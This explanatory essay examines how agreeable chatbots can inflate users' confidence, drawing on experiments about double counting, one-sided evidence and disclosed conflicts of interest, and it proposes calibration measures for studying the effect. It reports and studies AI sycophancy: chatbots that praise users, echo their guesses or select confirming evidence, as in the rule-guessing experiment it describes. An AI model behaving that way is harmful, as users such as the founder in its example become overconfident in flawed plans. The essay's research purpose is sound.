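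A long chat could produce both errors. The chatbot restates the founder's plan in its own words, so each reply looks like a new assessment, and the central claim becomes more familiar each time.

### People who talk to each other

Experiments on networks test whether people still double count when they can discuss a question. The persuasion-bias model predicts that well-connected people will have too much influence. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) tested this in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*. Groups of four people, each with a private clue about an unknown number, repeatedly passed on their estimates through a network whose layout they all knew. People with more listeners influenced the others' estimates more than they should have.

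Corazzini and colleagues' earlier experiment supports the model less clearly. Enke and Zimmermann describe its results as mixed and add that it can't isolate correlation neglect, because it focused on the opinion a group finally settled on. They also cite Kübler and Weizsäcker, who argued in a 2005 analysis of herding experiments that many people fail to notice when others are just following the crowd, and so read too much into each person's choice.

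The main evidence that people avoid double counting comes from outside the laboratory. In *Treasure Hunt* (2015), Mobius, Phan and Szeidl gave noisy clues to university students and followed how the information spread through their real conversations. A model in which students keep track of who first supplied a clue fitted better than one in which they double count a clue that reaches them by two routes.

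Two features of the treasure hunt probably made double counting less likely. Clues rarely travelled more than two steps from the person who first received them, so they had few chances to reach the same person again by another route. Friends can also say where they heard something. If one student says "Maria told me it was in the library" and another says the same, the listener knows that both reports came from Maria.

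Chatbots seldom label the user's own contributions in that way. When the founder reads that demand in her area appears strong, there may be nothing to remind her that she said so herself twenty minutes earlier. The treasure hunt suggests that people would use such labels, though its participants were not talking to a machine.

### Don't people usually update too little?

A serious objection is that if people are generally too cautious, a little double counting might bring them closer to the right answer. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments in which people see evidence and estimate the chance that a claim is true, and the most common finding is that they change their minds less than Bayes' rule requires. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews this research at length, and *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*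 (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) cites that review for the conclusion that underreaction predominates.

Giving each report too little weight might offset double counting for a short time. Suppose a chatbot's approval has a likelihood ratio of 4, but a cautious founder treats it as 2. Starting from 50%, she moves to 67% when she should move to 80%. If the chatbot then repeats itself and she counts the repetition as new evidence, she doubles her odds again and reaches 80%, so her two errors cancel out. After ten repetitions she is over 99.9% confident, when she should still be at 80%.

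More generally, suppose she is cautious and raises every likelihood ratio to a power c below 1. After n copies of one report with ratio L, she has multiplied her odds by L to the power cn, when she should have multiplied them by L once. She is underconfident while n is less than 1/c and overconfident once n exceeds it. The turning point is two reports at c = 0.5 and five at c = 0.2. Real people may become more cautious as evidence accumulates, which would put the turning point later, but a long chat leaves ample room for enough repeats to pass it.

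Caution also varies with the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people usually know which way evidence points but are unsure how much it should change their beliefs, so they react too little to strong evidence and too much to weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues found over-reaction to weak evidence in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets.

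This finding matters more to the founder than the general tendency towards caution, because approval from an agreeable chatbot is weak evidence. Suppose one approval has a true likelihood ratio of 1.06 and she treats it as 1.3. Starting from 50%, she moves to 57% when she should move to 51%. That error does little harm once, but it compounds if she also counts ten copies of the approval as ten separate reports, which takes her to 93%.

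Complexity affects the two errors differently. In Ba, Bohren and Imas (2025), *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation*, people underreacted in both simple and complex settings, but more in complex ones. In the Bonn experiment, people made larger errors when they had more to keep track of. These findings are compatible because a person in a complicated situation may react too weakly to each report and also fail to notice that several overlap. Her final confidence could then be too high or too low.

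People sometimes fail to combine evidence when they should. Piccione and Rubinstein (2024), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, start from the observation that people don't recognise two weak positive signals of a rare event as strong evidence when combined. In one example, a doctor and an AI independently flag a rare disease. Someone who averages their verdicts would put the chance of disease at 6.5% instead of 83.1% and miss the diagnosis.

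Averaging also limits what the Bonn experiment can show about confidence. Participants gave a single number and didn't say how sure they were of it, and an average can never exceed the highest report. The founder is judging a probability, which double counting can push far beyond what one reply would justify. Foster and colleagues and Yousif and colleagues did measure confidence, but they had no correct level to compare it with.

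How she asks the question may matter too. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked them either to infer an underlying state or to forecast a future outcome. Participants underreacted when inferring and overreacted when forecasting. Judging whether the plan is sound is closer to inference, and predicting next year's sales is a forecast, so the same encouraging reply could leave her too cautious about the plan and too optimistic about sales.

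## How people handle one-sided and biased sources

People show selection neglect when they ignore how the reports they see were chosen. If someone else chose the reports, this can make a person too confident even when she counts each one exactly once.

### Numbers that never reach the screen

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people allow for evidence that a source leaves out. Participants in Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, drawn at random by a computer from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and earned more for closer estimates. Each participant first saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. An automated source then showed some of the other five. If the participant had guessed above 100, it showed every remaining number above 100, and added lower ones only if fewer than three were above 100. If the participant had guessed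 below 100, it did the reverse. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

In one task the first number was 150, which pointed to a high guess. The source then showed 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But the source would have shown the other two numbers if they had been above 100, so each must have been 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. Counting both as 70 gives an overall average of (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110. The median answer was 120.

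A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each missing one. The others could have worked out this information themselves. The control group's median answer was 110. When the first number was low, the error went the other way. In a task that began with a 50, the median answer was 90 and the right answer was 96.7.

Participants scored about 0.5 on average on a scale where 0 is the right answer and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers, but few of them consistently made half the correction. Of the 224 people who took part in three versions of the task, about a third corrected fully or almost fully, and 51 ignored the missing numbers. Most of the others changed their approach from task to task.

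Most participants knew enough to make the correction. When Enke asked for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, almost 80% answered correctly. Participants seem to have erred because the missing numbers didn't come to mind. In one version the source picked numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct. Participants saw four of the eight numbers and should have assumed the other four averaged 100, but many still averaged only the four they saw.

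People neglected the missing numbers more when the arithmetic was harder. In two further versions, anyone who had guessed high could be sure that every missing number was a 70, so the correction was equally easy in both. The visible numbers were all 130 in one version and an awkward set such as 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the other. The awkward numbers raised the neglect score by 0.25 to 0.3. People who were busy averaging had less attention left for what was missing. A founder reading a detailed reply about rents, margins and suppliers may have the same difficulty, and she has no rule for working out how many facts the chatbot left out.

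A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the source had not shown cut the median score from 0.50 to 0.10, and the average from 0.50 to 0.30. Participants who first did six similar tasks, and learned the true answer after each round, still neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants rarely changed their answers after seeing that other people had reached different ones from the same numbers.

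Enke's source followed a fixed rule, whereas the human senders in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, chose which true evidence to show from a larger pool. Picking the most favourable items often distorted the message more than holding items back. Such selection is also harder to notice, because a listener who expects three facts may wonder about the third if given only two, but will not see that anything is missing if given three favourable ones.

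### Hearing one side of a case

Enke's participants had to infer that something was missing, but Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, repeatedly told theirs that it was. In one of the six legal cases they used, a drugstore manager had a union representative arrested for trespassing after he refused to stop talking to employees on the store floor, and the representative sued for false arrest. Everyone read a neutral summary, then either the plaintiff's arguments, the defendant's, or both. They then predicted how many of 20 jurors, all of whom had read both sides, voted for the plaintiff. The arguments added no facts to the summary, so the missing side was easy to imagine.

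Across the six cases, people who read only the plaintiff's side predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and people who read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5. Those who read both predicted 11.3. When actors delivered longer arguments on videotape, the gap between the one-sided groups grew from about three votes to nearly five.

Each person also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. People who heard one side gave slightly narrower ranges than people who heard both, averaging 10.4 votes compared with 11.1, although having less information should have made their ranges wider. Their predictions were no more accurate, and people who read only the plaintiff's side made less accurate ones. The difference in confidence appeared again with the videotapes. People who heard one side also narrowed their ranges from case to case, while people who heard both sides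 widened theirs.

Brenner and colleagues suggest this happens because confidence depends on how well the available evidence fits together. One lawyer's story fits together better than two lawyers' stories, and ten approving replies about a bicycle shop fit together better than five approving and five critical ones.

In a final experiment, half the participants first rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Answering this question cut the gap between the two groups' predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, participants expected the unseen arguments to be nearly as strong as those they had read. They apparently held this opinion already but did not use it to correct their predictions until they were asked about it.

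The participants in these studies didn't care who won. In *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022), participants read messages that they should have treated sceptically, some about neutral matters and some about themselves. They were less sceptical than with neutral messages when doubt meant believing something unwelcome about themselves, and no more sceptical when doubt would have flattered them. To doubt a chatbot's praise, the founder has to think less of her own plan, so she may correct even less than Brenner's participants did.

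### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

When advisers have a reason to mislead their clients, regulators often require them to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure helps the clients. Students saw six jars of coins for about ten seconds each from three feet away, and were paid more for accurate estimates of their value. Before estimating, they received a suggested value from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers were paid more when the student's estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. When advisers were paid for high estimates, the advice sheet either disclosed this in large type or did not mention it.

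Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

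Disclosure raised the advice by $4. The gap between the advice and the listener's estimate grew by only about $2.50, a change that could have been due to chance. Listeners made larger errors with disclosure than without it.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected listeners to discount the advice, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Both explanations require the adviser to know about the disclosure, so they may not apply when a founder reads that chatbots flatter. She could still discount the chatbot's advice too little, as the listeners did with their advisers.

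The jars are an imperfect test of that failure. Most people underestimated their value, which averaged $18.16, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. The warned listeners' estimates averaged $18.14, which is almost exactly right, but only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

A second experiment in the dissertation used the sale prices of local houses, which people could judge better. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested prices about $31,400 above their own private estimates, and listeners took off about $11,200. With disclosure, the exaggeration rose to $51,600 and the discount to $25,600. Listeners went from removing about a third of the exaggeration to half, but the remainder grew from roughly $20,000 to $26,000. Their average estimate did not rise by a statistically significant amount, but their earnings fell significantly,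 from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

These advisers had no other clients to lose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars but gave advisers reputations to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### Why people discount too little

Enke's hint and Brenner's question both worked by making people think of the missing evidence. But in the house experiment, the adviser wrote the warning by hand directly under the suggested price, and the people being advised still removed only half of the exaggeration.

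Listeners had difficulty correcting for the adviser's bias partly because they didn't know how large it was. To work that out, they would have needed to know how tempting the adviser found the bonus and how much a bonus distorts the judgment of someone trying to be fair. Cain argues that most people think of a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, although the bias is more often unintentional. Someone who trusts an adviser's honesty may therefore see nothing to correct. Many patients accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few can imagine that their own doctor is affected. When people know the exact size of a distortion, they can remove it, as Enke and Zimmermann's participants did.

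People also tend to start from the number they hear and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In an experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students answered questions on topics such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answers up, some that it came from a person trying to push them down, and some that it was random. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. Cain also describes a 1999 mock-jury study by Hastie, Schkade and Payne in which the plaintiff asked for either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, even though the judge had told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

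Anchoring matters for the founder because she starts from the chatbot's estimate rather than her own prior. Suppose her prior is 50% that her shop will last five years, and the chatbot gives it an 85% chance. She takes off 15 points for flattery and ends at 70%. If the chatbot would have given the same figure to a shop that was going to fail, its reply was no evidence and she should have stayed at 50%.

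### When people discount enough, or too much

Under favourable conditions, many people correctly adjust for missing information. In the version of Enke's experiment where every high number was 130, the median score was 0, although a minority still ignored what was missing.

People can also learn to distrust a source if it misleads them clearly enough. Blakey, Melis and colleagues (2025) found that adults followed an unreliable informant less often than a reliable one after only two or three misleading trials. The effect was larger with strong feedback, which the founder almost never gets. Only participants who received strong feedback consistently preferred the reliable informant when the two disagreed.

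Experiments on disclosing conflicts of interest have had mixed results, as Cain and Banker (2020) note in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, and that those results may not carry over to settings such as medicine. A flattering chatbot is probably more like a doctor with a conflict of interest than an obvious liar, since its replies mix praise with sound information and show no sign of intent to deceive.

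People can also discount advice too much. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers who gained from accuracy gave advice that averaged $1.68 too low. Their listeners knew that both sides wanted an accurate answer, yet their own guesses averaged another $2.27 lower. The honest advice deserved more weight than they gave it, though they may have been relying on their own brief look at the jar rather than distrusting the adviser.

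The founder could make a similar mistake by ignoring everything the chatbot tells her. Approval from one of the less agreeable models may still be useful evidence. A flattering chatbot raises fewer objections to her plan, but the ones it raises are no weaker.

### When the warning fades first

People who correctly discount a message when they hear it may stop discounting it over time. During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield compared soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not. The difference in their opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Psychologists call a delayed rise in persuasion the *sleeper effect*, and they usually study it using messages that come with a reason for distrust, such as an unreliable source. The proposed explanation is that people remember the arguments but stop connecting them with the reason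 for distrust.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. Right after reading a message, people who had a reason to distrust it still agreed with it slightly more than people who had not read it, and they almost never agreed less. The arguments may have justified some of that agreement, so the result doesn't prove that people discounted the message too little.

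Among people who had seen a message from a source they distrusted, agreement had risen by 0.08 standard deviations by the later test, usually a few weeks afterwards. But it rose by the same amount among people who had seen no message, so on average the distrusted messages gained no influence. Over the same period, agreement with messages from credible sources fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, so the gap between the two kinds of message narrowed mainly because the trusted ones lost influence.

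Agreement grew more than average when the arguments were persuasive on their own and the reason for distrust was strong enough to cancel their effect at first. It also grew more when people had the ability or motivation to think about the message, and when they learned of the reason for distrust only after reading it. In one experiment by Pratkanis and colleagues, agreement rose by 0.23 to 0.30 standard deviations when a disclaimer followed the message and fell by 0.08 when it came first.

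The founder would meet most of these conditions if she spent an evening discussing her shop with a chatbot and read an article about flattering chatbots the next morning. She cares about the subject, and she would have thought hard about the arguments before reading the warning. A few weeks later, she might remember the claim that the neighbourhood needs a repair shop but forget why she had doubted it. No study in the meta-analysis involved a chatbot, and most are decades old, so the size of any such effect on her is unknown.

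This could happen even if she remembered the chatbot. In Hovland and Weiss's early experiments, people could still name the untrustworthy source when asked, but apparently no longer thought of it when they considered the topic. In 1953, Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the source just before the later test. Agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among those who got the reminder and rose by 0.11 among those who did not. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, but both were in the direction we would expect if people still remembered the source and had only stopped connecting it with the message.

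## Measuring whether confidence has risen too far

In experiments with hidden numbers, researchers can calculate the right answer and compare people's answers with it. Nobody can do that for an evening's conversation about a bicycle shop, and the founder's increased confidence afterward is not evidence of a mistake.

Suppose 100 users each hold a different claim with 60% confidence, and 60 of the claims are true. They consult an honest source that is right 80% of the time. It agrees with 56 of the claims, 48 of which are true, so the users who hold them should rise to 86% confidence. The other 44 users hear a no and should fall to 27%. Measuring only the first group would show confidence rising by 26 points after the source agreed, and that rise would be justified for every user in the group.

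Now suppose the same 100 users talk to a chatbot that agrees with all of them, and their average confidence rises from 60% to 85%. The conversations didn't change which claims are true, so 60 of the claims are still true. The two conversations could look identical to any one user.

### Comparing confidence with truth

The most direct check is the *calibration gap*, which is average confidence minus the percentage of claims that are true. The gap is 0 before the agreeable conversation and 25 points afterwards.

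The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a person's confidence, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, uses this score because people can't improve their expected result by reporting anything other than their real belief. To see why, suppose a fraction p of some claims are true and a person reports confidence r in each. Her score will be

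p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Her choice of r doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p. At 60% confidence, the users score 0.24. At 85%, they score 0.24 + 0.25², or about 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% to everything.

| 100 users, 60 true claims | Average confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
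| Before any conversation | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| After an honest source | 60% | 0 | 0.16 |
| After a source that agrees with everyone | 85% | 25 points | 0.30 |
| After a source that echoes each user's guess | 60% | 0 | 0.48 |

The last row follows Batista and Griffiths's model, in which users voice their doubts in proportion to how strongly they feel them. Sixty users say their claim is true, 40 say it is false, and all become certain of what they said. Forty-eight of them are wrong, but their errors cancel in the average, so the gap is zero. Researchers therefore have to calculate the gap separately at each level of confidence. Among the 60 users who are certain their claims are true, it is 40 points.

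The score can improve because people are better calibrated or because they are better at telling true claims from false ones, so it helps to report the two separately. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to be cancerous, practised alongside an AI that was 94% accurate, and then judged new images alone. One group saw the AI's probabilities in a cautious form that understated its accuracy, and mostly learned to be less sure. Its calibration error, the part of the score that corresponds to (r − p)², fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, but its ability to tell the cells apart did not clearly improve more than that of the other groups.

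A single outcome can't show whether a founder was right to be 85% confident, and even ten claims are barely enough. Someone perfectly calibrated at 85% will still get six or fewer of ten claims right about one time in twenty. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that researchers often need 100 or more judgments to measure one person's miscalibration.

### When nobody knows the truth yet

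The shop's fate will take five years to emerge. Until then, researchers can use the rule that a rational person cannot expect her belief to move in a known direction. If H is the claim and d is a possible reply, her average confidence after the reply is

Σ_d P(d) P(H | d) = Σ_d P(H and d) = P(H)

which is her confidence before it. With the honest source, a user had a 56% chance of rising to 86% and a 44% chance of falling to 27%, which averages to 60%. She may rise by 26 points after a yes only because she would have fallen by 33 after a no.

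The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with witch trials observed by the confessor Friedrich Spee. Accusers took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, but they also took her staying as proof, saying the devil had held her back. Anyone who would become more confident of her guilt in either case should have been more confident from the start, or should not change their confidence based on what she does.

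If researchers follow many users discussing many different claims, and the users' confidence in their initial views rises on average, those users were not updating rationally, because they could have predicted the rise before the conversation. If they started out calibrated, the average rise equals the calibration gap that the conversation created, so researchers can measure the gap without learning which claims are true. But if they started out underconfident, the rise may have brought them closer to the truth.

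Researchers have to measure each change in the direction of the user's own view before averaging. Otherwise, if users who start at 70% rise to 85% and an equal number who start at 30% fall to 15%, the average change is zero. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem when testing language models by measuring whether the starting belief predicts the change. Even that test would fail in Batista and Griffiths's model, because an echoing chatbot leaves the average unchanged at every starting level. Researchers would have to group users by what they told the chatbot. Since users know what they have said, the rule also forbids average drift toward what they said.

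A rational person can still predict that her confidence will *probably* rise. A founder who is 90% confident might have a 90% chance of becoming 95% confident and a 10% chance of dropping to 45%, which averages to 90%. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst distinguishes the likely change from the average change and adds that someone who knows more than the founder may be able to predict her drift. With the honest source, average confidence rises from 60% to 74% among users whose claims are true and falls to 39% among the rest. An experiment that used only true claims would therefore find drift in perfectly rational people. An experiment in which everyone discussed the same claim might also find it, since they could all encounter the same supporting evidence.

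An adviser can misjudge the founder for a similar reason. Agranov and Detkova (2026) found in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects new information to move the other towards their own view. An accountant who gives the shop a 30% chance will expect honest evidence to discourage the founder, but the rule applies only to what the founder herself could have predicted.

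There are two theoretical objections to treating drift as irrational. First, Molavi (2021) proves in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* that almost any pattern of belief change is consistent with Bayes' rule if the person may have the wrong model of her evidence. Second, the naive user applies the rule perfectly and still drifts, because her model of the chatbot is wrong. Drift therefore shows that a user's updating or her model of the chatbot is wrong, but not which.

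Dorst's stronger objection is that average confidence can rise even when each step is rational. He asks the reader whether a string with missing letters, such as "FR_L", can be completed to make a word. If she finds a word, she becomes certain. If she finds none, she can't tell whether there is no word or she missed it, so she may reasonably stay near 50%. Her average confidence therefore rises over many puzzles. Arguments for a plan might likewise be easier to recognise than its flaws. But if half the puzzles have a solution and her average confidence is 60%, she has a calibration gap of 10 points whether or not she is irrational.

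One user's rise on one evening can't reveal drift, since more than half of the honest source's users also rose.

### Comparing movement with certainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive another test from the same rule. It compares how much people change their minds with how much certainty they gain. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a person's confidence. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a reply that takes her from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

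(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

For a rational person p − p′ averages zero, whatever p was, so movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working version gives the example of someone watching two coin tosses and estimating the chance that both are heads. She starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin is tails, she drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to her initial uncertainty.

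Users of the honest source pass the test because their movement and their fall in uncertainty both average 0.084. For users of the agreeable chatbot, movement is 0.063 but uncertainty falls by 0.113, so they have become surer without changing their minds enough. If their confidence climbs from 60% to 85% in ten equal steps, movement is only 0.006, which is much further below the fall in uncertainty. Asking for their confidence after every reply helps to reveal this larger gap.

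When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, they found that forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, so a shortfall in movement would be unusual. But a shortfall doesn't always mean overconfidence, because people who react too weakly to good evidence also move too little.

The test is least able to judge one person when her confidence rises smoothly, which is the case that matters here. It can show that someone has probably changed her mind too much. If she starts at 50% and researchers follow her until she learns the truth, rational updating gives at most a 5% chance of movement above 2.69. But the test can't show that one person has moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Each day without a gaffe should make an observer slightly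 more confident, so if none happens, her confidence will climb smoothly to certainty with almost no movement. The founder's smooth climb would be equally reasonable if every reply could have exposed a fatal flaw in her plan and none did. Researchers can't tell from her ratings alone whether the chatbot would have mentioned such a flaw.

The test also misses any change that starts from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Random error in people's ratings adds movement that looks like changes of mind. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) notes that this error biases the test and the regression on starting beliefs in the same direction. Ratings that are typically off by 5 points would add 0.05 to the measured movement over ten replies, offsetting almost half of the shortfall in the ten-step climb.

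### Comparing with a control group

A founder might become overconfident just by thinking about her shop for an hour. To test whether agreement is responsible, researchers need a control group of similar people who have the same conversation without the agreement. The comparison measures the effect of approval if the control group gets the same facts with no verdict, or the effect of a source that follows the user's opinion if the control group gets replies from an impartial source. Batista and Griffiths used an impartial source. Their participants tried to guess the rule behind sequences of three numbers, and one of the five chatbots took its examples from a prepared list regardless of the participant's guess.

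Comparison with a control group measures how much agreement changed people's confidence, but not how confident they should have been. If the group that heard agreement ends at 85% confidence and the control group at 70%, agreement added 15 points, but 70% might also be too high or too low.

Researchers could isolate the effect of repetition by varying how often a source agrees with a claim while holding the evidence fixed. They might tell participants who start out 50% confident in the claim that the source is right 80% of the time and has made a single judgment. The source would then state that judgment once, three times or ten times, with neutral remarks in the other turns to keep the conversations equally long. Participants in every group should end up 80% confident, so any increase with the number of repetitions is an error. Researchers could also express the error as the number of times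 a participant has counted the judgment. Counting it once multiplies the odds by 4, so someone who ends at 97%, or odds of about 32 to 1, has counted it about two and a half times.

Two more groups would make the result easier to interpret. In one, the source would repeatedly say no, to check that participants respond to repetition and not just to encouragement. In the other, ten independent sources would agree, which should raise confidence a great deal, so participants who stayed at 80% would be ignoring evidence.

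Asking for confidence after every reply shows when it rises, but many people repeat their last answer. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 ratings of an AI's accuracy from 240 people, who gave each rating just after learning whether the AI had been right. In 67.3% of cases the rating did not change. On average, people moved their ratings about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark, but about 95% as far when unchanged ratings were excluded. An unchanged rating could mean that the person learned nothing, rounded a small change away or was tired of being asked. Frequent questions might also make people think harder about their confidence than they normally would, so it is worth asking some participants only at the beginning and end.

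### What can spoil the comparison

Researchers can measure overconfidence by asking people for the probability of a specific claim that someone can eventually check. Many surveys instead ask how strongly people hold an opinion, and a move from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale can't show that anyone has become less accurate. The opinion may not be the kind of thing that is true or false, and if it is, the stronger view may be the more accurate one. A rating of 6 out of 7 also can't be converted into how often a person should turn out to be right.

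Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of estimates of a quantity, however much it swings, could be rational for someone who is uncertain enough about that quantity. If the founder's sales forecast goes from $200,000 to $300,000 and back, researchers also need to ask how wide a range she considers possible before they can judge the swings.

People who dislike a conversation may leave it. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, 16.1% of the people with the impartial source gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Suppose the whole impartial group would have averaged 60% confidence, but the 16% who left would have averaged 30%. The people who remain average about 66%, which makes the impartial source look worse for calibration than it was. Researchers should report how many people left each group and check how far the missing answers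 could change the result.

Participants may also guess what a study is about and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. This is a particular risk when testing warnings, because someone who has just read that chatbots flatter people knows she is supposed to sound less sure. Paying for accuracy gives her a reason to report what she really thinks. In the white-blood-cell experiment, participants' Brier scores in the final test determined their chance of winning a $4 bonus.

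A remedy can also fail even when it really lowers confidence. If a warning lowered the confidence of all 100 users of the agreeable chatbot from 85% to 50%, their Brier score would improve from 0.30 to 0.25, but they would have scored better by ignoring the conversation and staying at 60%. If the same warning made users of the honest source ignore it, their score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.24. A good trial of a remedy therefore includes both kinds of source, with true and false claims for each.

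## What short conversations with agreeable chatbots do to confidence

Researchers have tested the effects of agreement by having people talk briefly with chatbots that agree, disagree or do neither. Most of these experiments were about opinions, where nobody can say how confident a person should be. Batista and Griffiths's experiment is the most useful for judging calibration because its question had a right answer and one of its chatbots was impartial.

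### Guessing a rule

Batista and Griffiths told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule, adapting a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants guessed the rule and rated the chance that they were right from 0 to 100. A chatbot then showed them another sequence that followed the rule, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even, so someone who guessed "even numbers that go up by two" could discover her mistake only from a sequence that didn't go up by two.

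All five chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-5.1, with different instructions.

| Chatbot | Sequences it showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Taken from a prepared random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | Chosen to break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Agreeable | Its own choice, with instructions to praise the participant | 11.8% | No higher than +9.5 points |
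| Confirming | Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Unmodified | Its own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw the impartial list found the rule five times as often as people who used the unmodified chatbot. Nobody had told the unmodified chatbot to confirm anything, but its users' success at finding the rule and their confidence were statistically equivalent to those of people who used the confirming chatbot.

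A sequence that fits a narrow guess can look like strong evidence for it. Suppose the guess is "even numbers that go up by two", the true rule is "any three even numbers", and the numbers run from 2 to 20. Counting every order and allowing repeats, 1,000 sequences fit the true rule and only eight fit the guess. If the chatbot drew at random from the sequences that fit the rule, 8-10-12 would have a probability of 1/8 under the guess and 1/1,000 under the true rule, a likelihood ratio of 125. But a chatbot that picks a sequence to fit the guess could show 8-10-12 just as easily under either rule, so the ratio is 1.

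Batista and Griffiths report changes in confidence, not calibration, but their figures can be used to bound the gap between confidence and accuracy. Confidence in the impartial group fell by 57 points on average, so it must have started at 57% or higher. Everyone gave the first rating before the chatbots' behavior differed, so the other groups probably started at about the same level. Users of the unmodified chatbot would then have ended at 62% or higher, but only 6% of them were right, a gap of at least 56 points. The impartial group ended at 43% or lower with about 30% right, so it was overconfident by 14 points at most.

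Most of the overconfidence among users of the unmodified chatbot was probably there from their first guess, since so few of them were right even at the end. The chatbot added only about five points to it. It did more harm by not showing them the evidence that would have corrected them.

Showing people an impartial sample worked better than contradicting them. The disconfirming chatbot lowered confidence, and the difference from the confirming chatbot was far too large to be chance. More people found the rule with the disconfirming chatbot than with the confirming one (14.1% against 8.4%), but that difference was not statistically significant. A chatbot that argues with a founder might therefore make her less sure of her plan without making her any better at judging it.

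The impartial group's higher dropout rate does not explain its fall in confidence. Even if the 16% who gave no final rating had all risen from 0 to 100 in confidence, the group's average would still have fallen by 32 points.

The chatbots differed in which evidence they selected, but the experiment did not vary how often they repeated it, so it can show the effect of biased content but not of repetition. The median participant finished in only 5.4 minutes, and the stakes were low, since everyone who completed the experiment earned $1.10.

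### Praise and one-sided facts

An approving reply often praises the user and gives her reasons to think she is right. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested which of these matters. In their first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with a chatbot. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, another with one that questioned their views, and a third with an unmodified one. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, replaced gun control with abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

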